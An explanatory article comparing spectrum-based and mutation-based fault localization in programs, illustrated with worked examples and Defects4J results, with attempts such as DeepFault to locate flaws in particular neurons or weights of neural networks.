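# Fault localization in neural networks compared with locating a faulty line of code

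## Faults in programs and flaws in trained networks

Fault localization is the step of debugging in which someone finds the code responsible for a program's wrong results, before repairing it. Programmers mostly do this by hand, inserting print statements, pausing the program at chosen points and reading the code around them. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (de Souza, Chaim and Kon, 2016) reports that testing and debugging together can take up to 75% of development costs. Researchers have therefore built automatic methods, many of which run a program's tests and give each line a suspiciousness score, which ranks the line by its association with failure.

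Researchers have since adapted these methods to neural networks, the trained systems behind image classifiers and chatbots. The adapted methods rank a network's internal units, or the weights of the connections between them, instead of lines of code. This works only if wrong behavior is located somewhere in a network, much as a bug is located in a line of code, and researchers disagree about whether it is.

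### Failures, faults and tests

A failure is an observed wrong output on some input. A fault is the part of the program that causes its failures and that a fix would change. Suppose a theater gives a discount to customers aged 65 and over, but its ticket program checks whether the customer's age is greater than 65. The wrong comparison is always in the code, but it causes a failure only when a 65-year-old buys a ticket.

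Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, place a third term, error, between fault and failure. An error is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is dormant until it causes an error. When the 65-year-old reaches the counter, the program stores "no discount" (the error) and then prints the full price (the failure). If the performance is free, the program still stores the wrong value but prints the right price, so nobody notices. The paper defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error", which leaves room for a person's judgment about what the cause was. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that the meanings of failure, error and fault vary across standards and fields.

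Programmers detect failures with tests. *Dynamic Code Coverage with Progressive Detail Levels* (2013) defines a test as an input paired with its expected output; the program passes if it returns that output and fails otherwise. The ticket program passes at ages 30 and 70 and fails at 65. The passing runs are informative too. All three runs execute the faulty comparison, so a method that only recorded which lines ran during the failure would give no reason to suspect that line more than any other line that always runs.

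### Why the patch marks the place

To test a localization method, researchers need programs with faults whose locations are already known. They usually take the location from the patch, the code change a developer made to fix the fault. The reference location is the one they treat as correct when they score a method, and a method does well if it ranks that location near the top of its list.

Defects4J is a widely used collection of real faults from Java projects. For each fault, it supplies the faulty and fixed versions of the code, tests that expose the fault, and a list of the lines that the patch modified. According to *Learning How to Search* (2021), a fault is included only if the two versions differ by the minimum changes that the fix requires, with no unrelated tidying of the code, and at least one test fails on the faulty version and passes on the fixed one. *Defect Prediction Guided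 Search-Based Software Testing* (2021) says that the difference between the versions "indicates the location of the bug".

There is a decent argument for this convention. If two versions of a program differ in only a few lines, and one fails a test that the other passes, then those lines make the difference. This shows that changing those lines is enough to make the test pass, but it doesn't rule out other changes that would also work, and often there are some.

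Some program faults are hard to assign to a line because they consist of missing code. Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2016) report in *Evaluating & improving fault localization techniques* that 30% of real fixes only add code, so every statement in the faulty program is correct but something is missing. In one Defects4J fault, a function checked for several kinds of expression but lacked a check for one more. The developer put the new check after two existing ones, but it would have worked equally well before or between them. For such faults, Pearson and colleagues listed every workable position by hand and accepted any of them. They also had to decide what counts as finding a fault when the fix touches several statements, as 76% of real fixes do. They ran their comparisons three ways, requiring a method to find one of the faulty statements, half of them, or all.

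Explaining a fault and repairing it can involve different lines of code. In *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues (2017) gave 12 participants, 11 of them professional software engineers, 27 real bugs from two C programs. One bug was in `find`, a tool that lists files. When a user asked for files less than two days old, it instead listed those exactly two days old. The cause was a function that checks whether the user typed a plus or a minus sign and moves a pointer past the sign. The program calls this function twice, and by the second call the pointer is already past the sign. Böhme and colleagues describe four correct patches: save the pointer and restore it after the first call, pass the first call a copy, pass a copy to a different function, or move the pointer back by one. All four change the code around the calls and leave the line that moves the pointer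 as it was, although that line is the natural answer to where the bug is.

For most of the bugs, more than 75% of the participants independently named the same top location. They agreed less on how to fix the bugs. For 18 of the 27, at least one correct fix differed in its basic idea from the original developer's. The exact percentages should not carry much weight, because there were only a dozen participants and two programs, but the difference between agreement on location and agreement on repair is clear in the individual cases.

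A newer and much larger study supports the same conclusion. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) had AI agents repair the 854 bugs of a recent Defects4J version and the 500 Python tasks of SWE-bench Verified, another standard collection. They then examined cases where the same AI model had fixed the same bug at least twice under different conditions. The successful patches changed different lines in 44.7% of the Defects4J cases and 39.3% of the Python cases, but different files in only 9.9% and 11.6%, respectively. A patch is therefore a fairly reliable guide to which file contains the fault, but a much less reliable guide to which line.

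Some of those patches may also be wrong in ways the tests did not catch. Of the 290 patches submitted by participants in Böhme and colleagues' study, 97% passed the previously failing test, but only 63% passed code review. More than half of the rejected patches broke something that had worked. Anyone who claims to have repaired a program or a network therefore has to test what worked before as well as what failed.

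### A network small enough to work out by hand

A hypothetical network labels animal photographs "camel" or "cow" using three inputs, one each for a hump, horns and sand. Each input is 1 if the photo shows that feature and 0 if it does not. A real network would start from the color values of the pixels.

The inputs feed two neurons, A and B. A neuron is a computing unit that multiplies each input by a weight, a trained number that gives the strength of a connection, and adds the products. In this network, it also replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for those inputs.

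A = 1 × hump + 2 × sand

B = 2 × horns − 1 × sand

Neurons that compute at the same stage form a layer. The next layer, which is the last, turns the two activations into one output score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The network outputs the answer with the highest logit.

camel = 2 × A − 1 × B

cow = 2 × B − 1 × A

| Photo | Hump, horns, sand | A | B | Camel logit | Cow logit | Answer |
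|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camel in the desert | 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 | −3 | camel |
| Cow in a meadow | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 4 | cow |
| Cow on a beach | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | camel (wrong) |

The network's mistake on the beach photo is a failure in the same sense as the wrong ticket price. The network will also make the same mistake with every other horned, humpless animal on sand, so the mistake is part of a flaw. A flaw is a repeatable kind of wrong behavior in a trained model, and the term doesn't assume that the flaw is located in a particular part of the model.

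Changing any one of at least three weights makes the network label the beach cow correctly and keeps the other two photos' labels correct. The weight of 2 from sand to neuron A looks like the fault, and setting it to 0 gives the beach cow logits of −1 for camel and 2 for cow. But raising the weight from horns to B from 2 to 4 instead also works, giving logits of 1 and 4, as does raising the weight from B to the cow logit from 2 to 6. The three photos give no reason to prefer any of these repairs, even though the network has only eight weights, compared with billions in large language models.

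The network's response to sand is also spread across more than one neuron. Moving the cow from the meadow to the beach raises neuron A's activation by 2 and lowers neuron B's by 1, so detecting sand from the activations requires a weighted combination of both. Researchers call such a combination a direction. A large network can represent more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions, which is known as superposition.

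In a classical network like the one above, each layer replaces what the previous layer produced. In a transformer language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, each layer instead adds its output to a running vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into one logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A direction in such a model is often a direction in the residual stream. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes a direction from a component, such as a neuron, which is a place where computation happens.

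### Nobody wrote the weights

The camel network's weights are made up for illustration, but training sets the weights of a real network. A training program runs the network on an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the difference. It repeats this with many examples. If every camel in the training photos stood on sand and every cow on grass, weights that treat sand as a sign of a camel would do well in training, because the photos would include no counterexample.

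People choose the photographs, the number of neurons and layers, and settings such as the size of each adjustment, but not the value 2 for the connection from sand to A.

De Souza and colleagues write that a fault in a program "is inserted by a developer who wrote the program", so one can compare the faulty line with what the developer meant it to do. *The landscape of software failure cause models* (2016) defines a software fault as a minimal set of deviations from correct code. A single weight in a neural network has no intended value to deviate from. Repairing the network does not reveal one either, whereas a fixed program shows what the faulty code should have been. If engineers retrain the network on better photographs, nearly every weight will usually change, so comparing the two versions does not show where the flaw was.

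The parts of a program still correspond loosely to the parts of a network, and methods adapted from programs to networks rely on some version of the following matches.

| In the network | Nearest thing in the program | Where the likeness ends |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Line of code | A line runs or does not run; an activation can take many values |
| Weight | Constant used in a line | A programmer picked the constant for a reason; training set the weight |
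| Direction | Value stored across several variables | The variables have names and fixed uses; the same neurons can serve many directions |
| Training example | Requirement that the programmer worked from | One example shifts a great many weights slightly |
| Training setting | Option of the compiler, the tool that turns code into a runnable program | A compiler option should leave correct results unchanged; a training setting can alter every weight |

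### Four views and two questions

Researchers disagree about where a model's flaw is. Some place it in particular neurons or weights, which one can pick out and change. Others place it in directions spread over many neurons. Others locate the fault in the training process, whether in the data, the reward (a score that some kinds of training push the model to raise) or the settings, and see the weights as only carrying its result. Still others hold that a flaw has a location only relative to a chosen repair, so a different repair would give it a different location.

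Researchers can test these views in two ways. When they already know where a flaw is, for instance because they planted it by altering chosen weights, they can check whether localization methods find it there. They can also check whether a repair aimed at a flaw's known location works better than a change elsewhere in the network or a new round of training.

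## How spectrum-based fault localization ranks lines of code

Researchers studied fault localization in ordinary programs long before they studied it in neural networks. Spectrum-based fault localization is the approach they have studied most. A spectrum records which parts of a program ran in each passing and failing test. The approach ranks a line higher when more failing tests and fewer passing tests execute it. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (2018) credits Collofello and Cousins with proposing the approach.

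### From test runs to a ranked list

The programmer starts with a set of tests, at least one of which fails. A coverage tool runs them and records which lines each test executes. A line counts once per test, however many times it runs. For each line, the localization tool then counts the failing tests that executed it, the failing tests that did not, and the same two numbers for the passing tests. A formula turns these four counts into a suspiciousness score, and the tool sorts the lines by score.

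*An Empirical Study of Fault Localization in Python Programs* (2023) lists Tarantula, Ochiai and D* as widely used formulas. In the formulas below, f of the F failing tests and p of the P passing tests execute the line.

Tarantula = (f / F) / (f / F + p / P)

Ochiai = f / √(F × (f + p))

D* = f² / (p + (F − f))

Tarantula compares the share of failing tests that execute the line with the share of passing tests that do. The score is 1 if only failing tests execute the line, 0 if only passing tests do, and 0.5 if the two shares are equal. Ochiai is the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of the share of failing tests that execute the line, f / F, and the share of tests executing the line that fail, f / (f + p). D* raises f to an adjustable exponent, represented by the star and usually set to 2, then divides the result by the number of tests that lower the line's score, which are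 the passing tests that execute it and the failing tests that don't.

The formulas can disagree about a line that only some of the failing tests execute. Suppose 100 tests fail, and a line runs in only one of them and in no passing test. Tarantula gives it a score of 1, the same as a line that runs in all 100 and in no passing test. Ochiai gives it 0.1. De Souza and colleagues report an early comparison in which Ochiai located faults better than Tarantula, because it separated the lines near the top of the list more clearly.

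### The middle of three numbers

Jones and Harrold (2005), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique*, work through a short program that should print the middle one of three numbers, x, y and z. The program stores its answer in a variable m, which it first sets to z. If y is less than z, the program checks two cases. The middle number is y if x is less than y, and x if x is between y and z. Line 7 handles the second case and contains the fault, because it stores y in m instead of x.

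The program has six tests. It passes on the inputs (3, 3, 5), (1, 2, 3), (3, 2, 1), (5, 5, 5) and (5, 3, 4). On (2, 1, 3) it prints 1 instead of 2.

| Line | Code | Failing tests that execute it (of 1) | Passing tests that execute it (of 5) | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read x, y, z | 1 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 2 | m = z | 1 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 3 | if y < z | 1 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
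| 4 | if x < y | 1 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 5 | m = y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | else if x < z | 1 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 7 | m = y (the fault) | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 8–12 | the branch for y ≥ z | 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | print m | 1 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

The failing test and one passing test execute line 7, so Tarantula gives it 1 / (1 + 1/5) = 0.83 and Ochiai gives it 1 / √2 = 0.71. Line 6 also runs in a second passing test, (5, 3, 4), which lowers its scores to 1 / (1 + 2/5) = 0.71 and 1 / √3 = 0.58. Line 1 runs in every test and gets 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 and 1 / √6 = 0.41. Line 7 ranks first, so a programmer who follows the ranking checks the faulty line first. All three formulas must give the same order when there is a single failing test, because the lines it executes differ only in p, the number of passing tests that execute them.

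The passing test that executes line 7 is (3, 3, 5). There x and y are equal, so storing the wrong one makes no difference. Testers call such a test coincidentally correct. *Theoretical Analysis and Empirical Study on the Impact of Coincidental Correct Test Cases*, by Wu, Liu and colleagues, examines how these tests affect the rankings when a program has several faults. In this example, without (3, 3, 5), no passing test would execute line 7, and both Tarantula and Ochiai would give it a score of 1. Tarantula's score for line 6 would be 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 0.80. Including (3, 3, 5) lowers the faulty line's score and narrows its Tarantula lead over line 6 from 0.20 to 0.12.

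Jones and Harrold also tested a stricter method, which starts with the lines that the failing test executed and removes every line that any passing test also executed. It would have found nothing here, because the passing test (3, 3, 5) takes exactly the same path through the program as the failing test (2, 1, 3). They designed Tarantula to tolerate passing tests that sometimes execute the fault.

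### What the counts leave out

A suspiciousness score measures correlation with failure, so a harmless line can score higher than the faulty one. The ticket program from the previous section, for example, passes at ages 30 and 70 and fails at 65. All three tests execute the faulty comparison, so its Tarantula score is 0.5. The line that stores "no discount" runs at 65 and 30 but not at 70, so its score is 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 0.67. Ochiai and D* also rank this line first. A programmer who looked there would probably notice the faulty comparison just above, but in a larger program the cause can be much further from the line that shows its effect.

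Lines that always run together get the same score. In the middle-of-three program, lines 1, 2, 3 and 13 run in every test, so their four counts are identical and no formula can separate them. Researchers rank such ties in different ways. Jones and Harrold give all four lines rank 7, the number of lines a programmer might have to read to reach the last of them. *Evaluating and improving fault localization* (Pearson, Campos and colleagues, 2017), the conference paper from the study of missing code described earlier, uses the average position, which would be 5.5 here.

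Missing code has no counts, so a ranking can at best put a neighboring line near the top, and sometimes that line isn't ranked either. Many tools don't rank a line that contains only a closing brace, even when the missing code belongs there. They also leave out declarations, such as the line that sets a variable's type. About 3% of the real faults in Defects4J involve only code of this kind, which never executes.

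When a program has several faults, failures caused by one can lower the ranking of another. Suppose ten tests fail, six because of one faulty line and four because of another, and no passing test executes either line. Ochiai gives the two faults 6 / √60 = 0.77 and 4 / √40 = 0.63. A harmless line that runs in all ten failing tests and five passing ones gets 10 / √150 = 0.82 and outranks both. Tarantula would do better in this case, giving both faults a score of 1. Jones and Harrold suggest fixing one fault at a time, then rerunning the tests and making a new ranking before looking for the next. In an earlier study, they applied Tarantula to versions of a program with up to five faults, and it could identify at least one of them.

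### Changing the program instead of counting

An intervention changes or removes part of a system to see whether the output changes. Mutation-based fault localization does this with lines of code. A tool makes many copies of the faulty program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus. It then runs all the tests on every mutant. If changing a line makes a failing test pass without breaking the passing ones, the tool treats that line as likely to be faulty.

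Two mutants of the ticket program are enough to correct its ranking. One changes the comparison from "greater than 65" to "greater than or equal to 65". The 65-year-old then gets the discount, and the tests at 30 and 70 still pass. The other changes the "no discount" line to store "discount". That also fixes the price for the 65-year-old, but it gives the 30-year-old a discount too, so a test that used to pass now fails.

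MUSE, a well-known method of this kind, scores a mutant as a − r × b, where a is the number of failing tests that the mutant makes pass and b is the number of passing tests that it makes fail. The factor r corrects for how common the two outcomes are. It is the total of a over all mutants divided by the total of b, here 2 / 1 = 2. The mutant of the comparison scores 1 − 2 × 0 = 1, and the mutant of the "no discount" line scores 1 − 2 × 1 = −1. A line's score is the average of its mutants' scores, so the faulty comparison now ranks above the harmless line. All three coverage formulas ranked them the other way round.

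Metallaxis, another such method, uses a looser criterion and counts a failing test as affected if the mutant changes the test's result in any way, even to a different failure. It then applies Ochiai's formula to these counts and gives each line the score of its highest-scoring mutant. In the ticket program, the comparison gets 1 and the "no discount" line gets 0.71.

A mutation tool has to rerun the whole test suite for every mutant, which is slow. Pearson and colleagues needed more than 100,000 hours of processor time to apply mutation-based methods to 3,390 faults. The tool also makes only certain kinds of small change, so it can miss a fault whose fix requires a larger one. And since a fault often has several valid fixes, the line the tool identifies depends partly on which changes it tries.

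Delta debugging, which Andreas Zeller introduced in 1999, experiments with the differences between a run that fails and a run that works. Suppose a web page crashes a browser. A delta debugging tool deletes part of the page and loads the rest. If the browser still crashes, the tool keeps the shorter page and tries to shorten it further. If it doesn't, the tool restores that part and deletes another. The tool stops when deleting any single remaining piece would prevent the crash. The same procedure can work on the changes between an old version of a program that passed a test and a new one that fails it.

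Jones and Harrold describe a version of the technique, called Cause Transitions, that works inside a running program. It pauses a passing run and a failing run at the same point, copies part of the memory from one into the other, and lets the program finish. It repeats this with smaller and smaller parts to find the smallest difference in memory that produces the failure. It does this at several points in the program and reports where the responsible difference moves from one variable to another.

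Unlike counting, these methods can establish that a change affects the outcome. The two approaches can also be combined. *Extending Delta Debugging Minimization for Spectrum-Based Fault Localization* (2026) pairs delta debugging with several coverage formulas, including Tarantula, Ochiai and D*.

### Early results and a proof about formulas

Jones and Harrold compared Tarantula with four other methods on 122 faulty versions of seven small C programs, each version with one planted fault. Tarantula, which counts the passing and failing tests that run each line, led to the fault within the first 1% of the executable code in 14% of the versions, and within the first 10% in 56%. The best variant of Cause Transitions, which intervenes in the program's execution, reached the fault within the first 10% in about 36% of its runs. It was also much slower, taking more than two hours on one program where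 Tarantula took about 30 seconds.

Tarantula did even better on a larger program, Space, finding 40% of 30 faults within the first 1% of the code. But Space has 6,218 executable lines, so 1% is about 62 lines, compared with one or two in the smallest of the other programs. Such percentages make a method look better on large programs than it would seem to someone reading through the list. Jones and Harrold also assumed that programmers recognize a fault when they reach it, which they said needed testing with people.

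Other researchers tried to prove which formula is best. Le, Thung and Lo (2013) recount in *Theory and practice, do they match?* that Xie and colleagues proved that two families of formulas outperform all others, including Tarantula and Ochiai, under certain assumptions. The most important assumption is that the program contains exactly one fault. Every failing test must then execute the faulty line, since nothing else could have made it fail. A formula can therefore safely rank the lines that every failing test executed above all other lines.

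Op2, from one of the two winning families, has this property.

Op2 = f − p / (P + 1)

The fraction is always less than 1, so a line that more failing tests execute always ranks higher, and the passing tests only break ties. This is the best policy if there is one fault and all the test results are right, but it works poorly if there are two faults, because there may be no faulty line that every failing test executes. Even one mislabeled test can cause a similar problem. If a tester wrongly marks a passing test as failing, and that test skips the faulty line, the faulty line ranks below every line that all the tests marked as failing execute.

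Le and colleagues tested the result on 199 faulty versions of 10 programs. Ochiai and Tarantula both did significantly better than three of the five formulas that the proof had identified as best. Ochiai also did better than the other two, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They explain that many practical settings don't satisfy one of the proof's assumptions.

Some researchers have looked for formulas using genetic programming, an automatic search that repeatedly alters and recombines formulas and keeps the ones that do well. Xie and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Analysis of GP-Evolved Risk Evaluation Formulas for SBFL* that four formulas found this way are also maximal, meaning that no other formula is better in every case. Some of the four have features that seem to go against human intuition about what makes a line suspicious.

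### Planted faults and real faults

By the mid-2010s, mutation-based methods seemed to outperform the coverage formulas. *Assessing and Comparing Mutation-based Fault Localization Techniques* (2016) cites a result in which the mutation-based method MUSE was 25 times more precise than localization based on statement coverage. Most of the evidence for such comparisons came from artificial faults, which researchers, students or mutation tools had put into working programs.

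Pearson and colleagues tested whether the comparisons hold for faults that programmers make by accident. They collected ten published claims that one method beats another and checked each on 2,995 artificial faults and 310 real faults from Defects4J. To make the artificial faults, they started with the repaired version of each program and mutated the statements that the repair had changed. The two kinds of fault were therefore in the same places in the same programs, and the same tests exposed them.

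The results on the artificial faults matched seven of the ten claims, although most of the differences were too small to matter in practice. The results on the real faults matched none of the claims, because four of the differences were reversed and the other six were not statistically significant.

The table gives results for six of the seven methods compared. Each number is the average share of the program's statements that the method ranked at or above the first faulty one, so lower is better.

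| Method | Artificial faults | Real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Metallaxis (mutation) | 4.3% | 7.5% |
| Op2 (coverage) | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| D* (coverage) | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| Ochiai (coverage) | 5.1% | 4.1% |
| Tarantula (coverage) | 5.7% | 4.3% |
| MUSE (mutation) | 7.8% | 20.6% |

The results for MUSE are fairly easy to explain, because a single mutation could always reverse an artificial fault but almost never a real one. For example, if a mutation tool created a fault by changing a plus to a minus, MUSE can change it back, and every failing test will then pass.

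When Pearson and colleagues ranked the seven methods separately on each real fault and averaged the ranks, Metallaxis came first, but its overall average score is poor because it sometimes fails badly. About 10% of the real faults involve a statement that the mutation tool cannot change, for example because deleting it would stop the program from compiling, and Metallaxis puts such statements at the bottom of its list. Choosing Metallaxis therefore means accepting occasional bad failures in exchange for results that are usually a little better.

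Op2, the best formula in theory, did better than Ochiai on the artificial faults but worse on the real ones. This is roughly what one would expect, because the proof relies on every failing test executing the faulty line. Most real fixes change several statements, and a failing test may execute only some of them. Even so, the choice among coverage formulas mattered very little. After Pearson and colleagues accounted for some faults being harder to find than others, it explained no more than 2% of the remaining variation in the results.

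Averages are a poor guide to whether a programmer would find the fault, because programmers read only the top of the list. In a survey that Pearson and colleagues cite, 98% of practitioners said that a localization tool is useful only if the fault appears in its top ten. On all 395 real faults in the collection, D* and Metallaxis each put at least one faulty statement in the top ten for 39%, but they tended to succeed on different faults. A hybrid that averaged a mutation score and a coverage score reached 45%, the best result in the study. When a fault had several faulty statements, getting all of them into the top ten was much harder, and the hybrid did this for 26%.

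Others have questioned how researchers measure accuracy. *Evaluating the Impact of Experimental Assumptions in Automated Fault Localization* (2023) tested 19 methods on 352 faults from 46 C programs. Three common simplifying assumptions made the methods look up to 38% more effective than they were, and 55% of the published experiments it surveyed had made at least one of them. Steimann, Frenkel and Abreu had already concluded in *Threats to the Validity and Value of Empirical Assessments of the Accuracy* (2013) that such assessments depend on so many uncertain factors that they "are of limited value". That seems too harsh for Pearson and colleagues' experiment, which changed only the kind of fault and kept the programs, places and tests the same. But it is a good reason not to read much into a difference of one percentage point between two formulas.

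The difference between artificial and real faults also matters for neural networks. A localization method can have an advantage in finding a flaw that researchers planted if it relies on the same kind of change they used to plant it. It would lose that advantage on a flaw that arose in training.

### Language models as fault locators

Coverage counts contain no information about the content of the code or the problems users reported. Heiden, Grunske and colleagues (2019), in *An evaluation of pure spectrum-based fault localization techniques for large-scale software systems*, concluded that locating faults in large systems requires additional information, such as bug reports and the history of each line. A language model can read the code, bug reports and line histories, and it can compare the code with the expected behavior described in a bug report.

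Xiao, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Fault Localization*, gave four models a faulty Java file and asked which lines were wrong. An answer counted as correct only if it named every faulty line and no others. They asked each model each question 13 times and estimated the chance that at least one of ten answers would be correct. The estimates were between 50% and 69% for 163 faults that people had planted in small programs, but between 3% and 6% for the real faults in Defects4J. Giving the models the bug report raised the Defects4J estimates to between 12% and 24%.

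Scores fell sharply as the number of faulty lines rose. With the bug report, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 46% on files with one faulty line and 11% on files with two. On files with four or more, all four models scored below 2%. A model's consistency did not indicate its accuracy. On the small programs, GPT-4.1 mini typically gave the same answer all 13 times, yet it found the faulty lines less often than Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose answers varied more.

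These scores are not comparable with the 39% for D*. D* needed to put only one faulty statement among its ten guesses, while the models had to name the complete set. D* also had the test results, which the models lacked, but the models were given the right file. On average, 41% of the lines Gemini 2.5 Flash named were faulty when it had the bug report, which may be a fairer measure of the models' usefulness.

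All four models date from late 2024 or early 2025, and two were already small, inexpensive versions then, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, a paper from October 2026, has the subtitle "Frontier-Model-Based Fault Localization at the Accuracy Ceiling". High scores on a public benchmark need some caution, because the Defects4J fixes have been online for years and a model trained on them may have memorized where a fault is instead of working it out.

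Newer systems do more than read a single file. Among the six that Shi and colleagues used in their study of repair, some follow the connections between parts of the code, some use tools to explore it, and others narrow the search in stages. Some newer systems also combine a language model with older localization techniques. *SieveFL* (2026), for example, uses coverage data from running the program to discard unlikely methods (named blocks of code). A language model then chooses among those that remain, so it has less code to read. More accurate localization may not lead to better repairs, whether by AI agents or human programmers.

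## The view that a flaw sits in particular neurons or weights

The simplest way to adapt fault localization to neural networks is to apply the same method to neurons or weights and expect the flaw to appear near the top of the ranked list. DeepFault (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019), which its developers describe as the first tool to do this, looks for "suspicious neurons whose weights have not been calibrated correctly". In *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) apply the idea to single weights. They argue that poor training puts faults in networks just as poor programming puts them in code.

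There is a reasonable argument for looking there. A trained network's answer depends only on its input, structure and weights, so for the same structure to give the right answer to the same input, some of the weights would have to be different. In the camel network, changing one weight was enough to correct the answer for the beach cow. But people who hold this view go further and believe that a few weights are badly set while the rest are roughly right, so the bad ones are worth finding even among millions.

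### Every weight runs on every input

A spectrum is informative because a program skips some of its lines in some of its tests. In a dense network, where every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next, nothing is skipped. All eight weights of the camel network take part in the calculation for all three photos, so each weight "runs" in the one failing test and in both passing tests. Every weight therefore gets the same scores (0.5 for Tarantula, 0.58 for Ochiai and 0.5 for D*), and coverage in the programmer's sense can't distinguish one from another.

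DeepFault gets around this by treating a neuron as having run on an input if its activation is above a threshold that the user sets in advance. This gives the formulas the yes-or-no record they need to rank neurons, but it makes the ranking depend on the threshold. In the camel network, for example, neuron A's activations on the desert camel, the meadow cow and the beach cow are 3, 0 and 2, and neuron B's are 0, 2 and 1. Only the beach cow is a failure.

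| Threshold | Photos on which A is active | Photos on which B is active | Tarantula score of A | Tarantula score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | desert camel, beach cow | meadow cow, beach cow | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | desert camel, beach cow | meadow cow | 0.67 | 0 |
| 2.5 | desert camel | none | 0 | undefined |

The network is the same in every row, but a threshold of 0 gives a tie, 1.5 puts suspicion on A alone, and 2.5 clears A. Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, call DeepFault's threshold arbitrary. Their own method also needs a threshold. They set it to 0, which is a natural choice for neurons that replace negative totals with zero but would produce the tie here.

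### How DeepFault ranks neurons

DeepFault runs the network on a set of labeled test images and counts how often each neuron was active or inactive when the network answered correctly and when it answered incorrectly. This gives the four counts that the formulas need. It counts only neurons in the hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output. Eniser and colleagues treat the input neurons as correct by construction because these only hold the pixels. They also exclude the output neurons, which only add up the values from the last hidden layer.

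DeepFault uses Tarantula, Ochiai or D* (with an exponent of 3 instead of the usual 2) to calculate each neuron's score from the four counts, then selects the k neurons with the highest scores. If two neurons tie, it ranks the one closer to the output higher. It ranks the neurons separately for each class of image, because images of the same class tend to activate the same neurons.

Eniser and colleagues select a group of neurons because, they say, finding a single defective neuron "has limited value" when the output combines the contributions of many. This is sensible, but it makes the comparison with code less exact. A programmer reads down a ranked list of lines hoping to find one that explains the failure, but DeepFault's list of neurons has no such entry.

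They also had no reference locations to score the list against, since nobody knew which neurons, if any, were defective. So they tested it indirectly, by slightly changing the pixels of correctly classified images to raise the activations of the selected neurons. For every pixel, DeepFault calculates how much a small change would raise each neuron's activation, averages this over the k neurons, and shifts the pixel accordingly, by at most 10% of its range. They reasoned that if the neurons were badly trained, raising their activations would send bad information through the network and make its answer wrong.

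The experiment used six small networks. Three classified handwritten digits from MNIST with 95% to 97% accuracy, and each had 150 or 160 hidden neurons. The other three sorted the small color photos of CIFAR-10 into ten classes, such as dogs and cars, with 70% to 76% accuracy. The table gives the share of altered images that each network still classified correctly, using the smallest k tried for each dataset. A lower share means that exciting the neurons did more damage.

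| Network | k | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| MNIST 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| MNIST 3 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10 1 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10 2 | 10 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10 3 | 10 | about 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

On the first MNIST network, exciting the neuron with the highest Ochiai suspiciousness score left 16% of the images correctly classified, compared with 59% for a randomly chosen neuron. The random neurons came from roughly the same layers as the suspicious ones, so differences in depth alone shouldn't explain the gap.

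D* did no better than random selection on any of the CIFAR-10 networks, and Ochiai barely differed from random on the third. The choice among these formulas can therefore decide whether the method works at all on neural networks, though it hardly matters in ordinary programs. Eniser and colleagues suggest that D* failed because it mostly picked neurons in the early layers, which have less influence on the final decision.

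### Influence is not a defect

Eniser and colleagues conclude from the experiment that the selected neurons' weights are insufficiently trained. That doesn't follow from the fact that exciting those neurons makes the network's answer wrong, and their explanation of the D* result hints at why. If a neuron near the output does more damage because it has more influence on the decision, then the damage measures the neuron's influence rather than how well its weights were trained.

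In the camel network, for example, the two logits are 2A − B and 2B − A, so the network answers "camel" exactly when A's activation is higher than B's. Raising A far enough makes the network label any cow a camel. The same would happen if someone had first corrected A by zeroing its weight from sand, so the test would give the same result for the faulty neuron and the repaired one.

A neuron that works correctly can also get a high suspiciousness score. Suppose a network that reads digits sometimes mistakes a 3 for an 8, and one of its neurons responds to closed loops. That neuron will be active on the sloppy 3s whose ends nearly touch, which the network gets wrong, and inactive on the ordinary 3s, which it gets right. All three formulas will therefore rank it near the top for the class "3". Changing an image of a 3 to excite this neuron will add faint strokes that close the loops, and the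 network will classify the image as an 8. But the network needs a neuron like this to recognize an 8.

Random neurons are a weak comparison because many of them have little effect on the output. A better test would be to excite neurons that strongly influence the output but have low suspiciousness scores. If this degraded the output as much as exciting the suspicious neurons did, the scores would add nothing. Another test would be to adjust the suspicious neurons' weights and see whether the original errors went away. Eniser and colleagues did not repair any weights.

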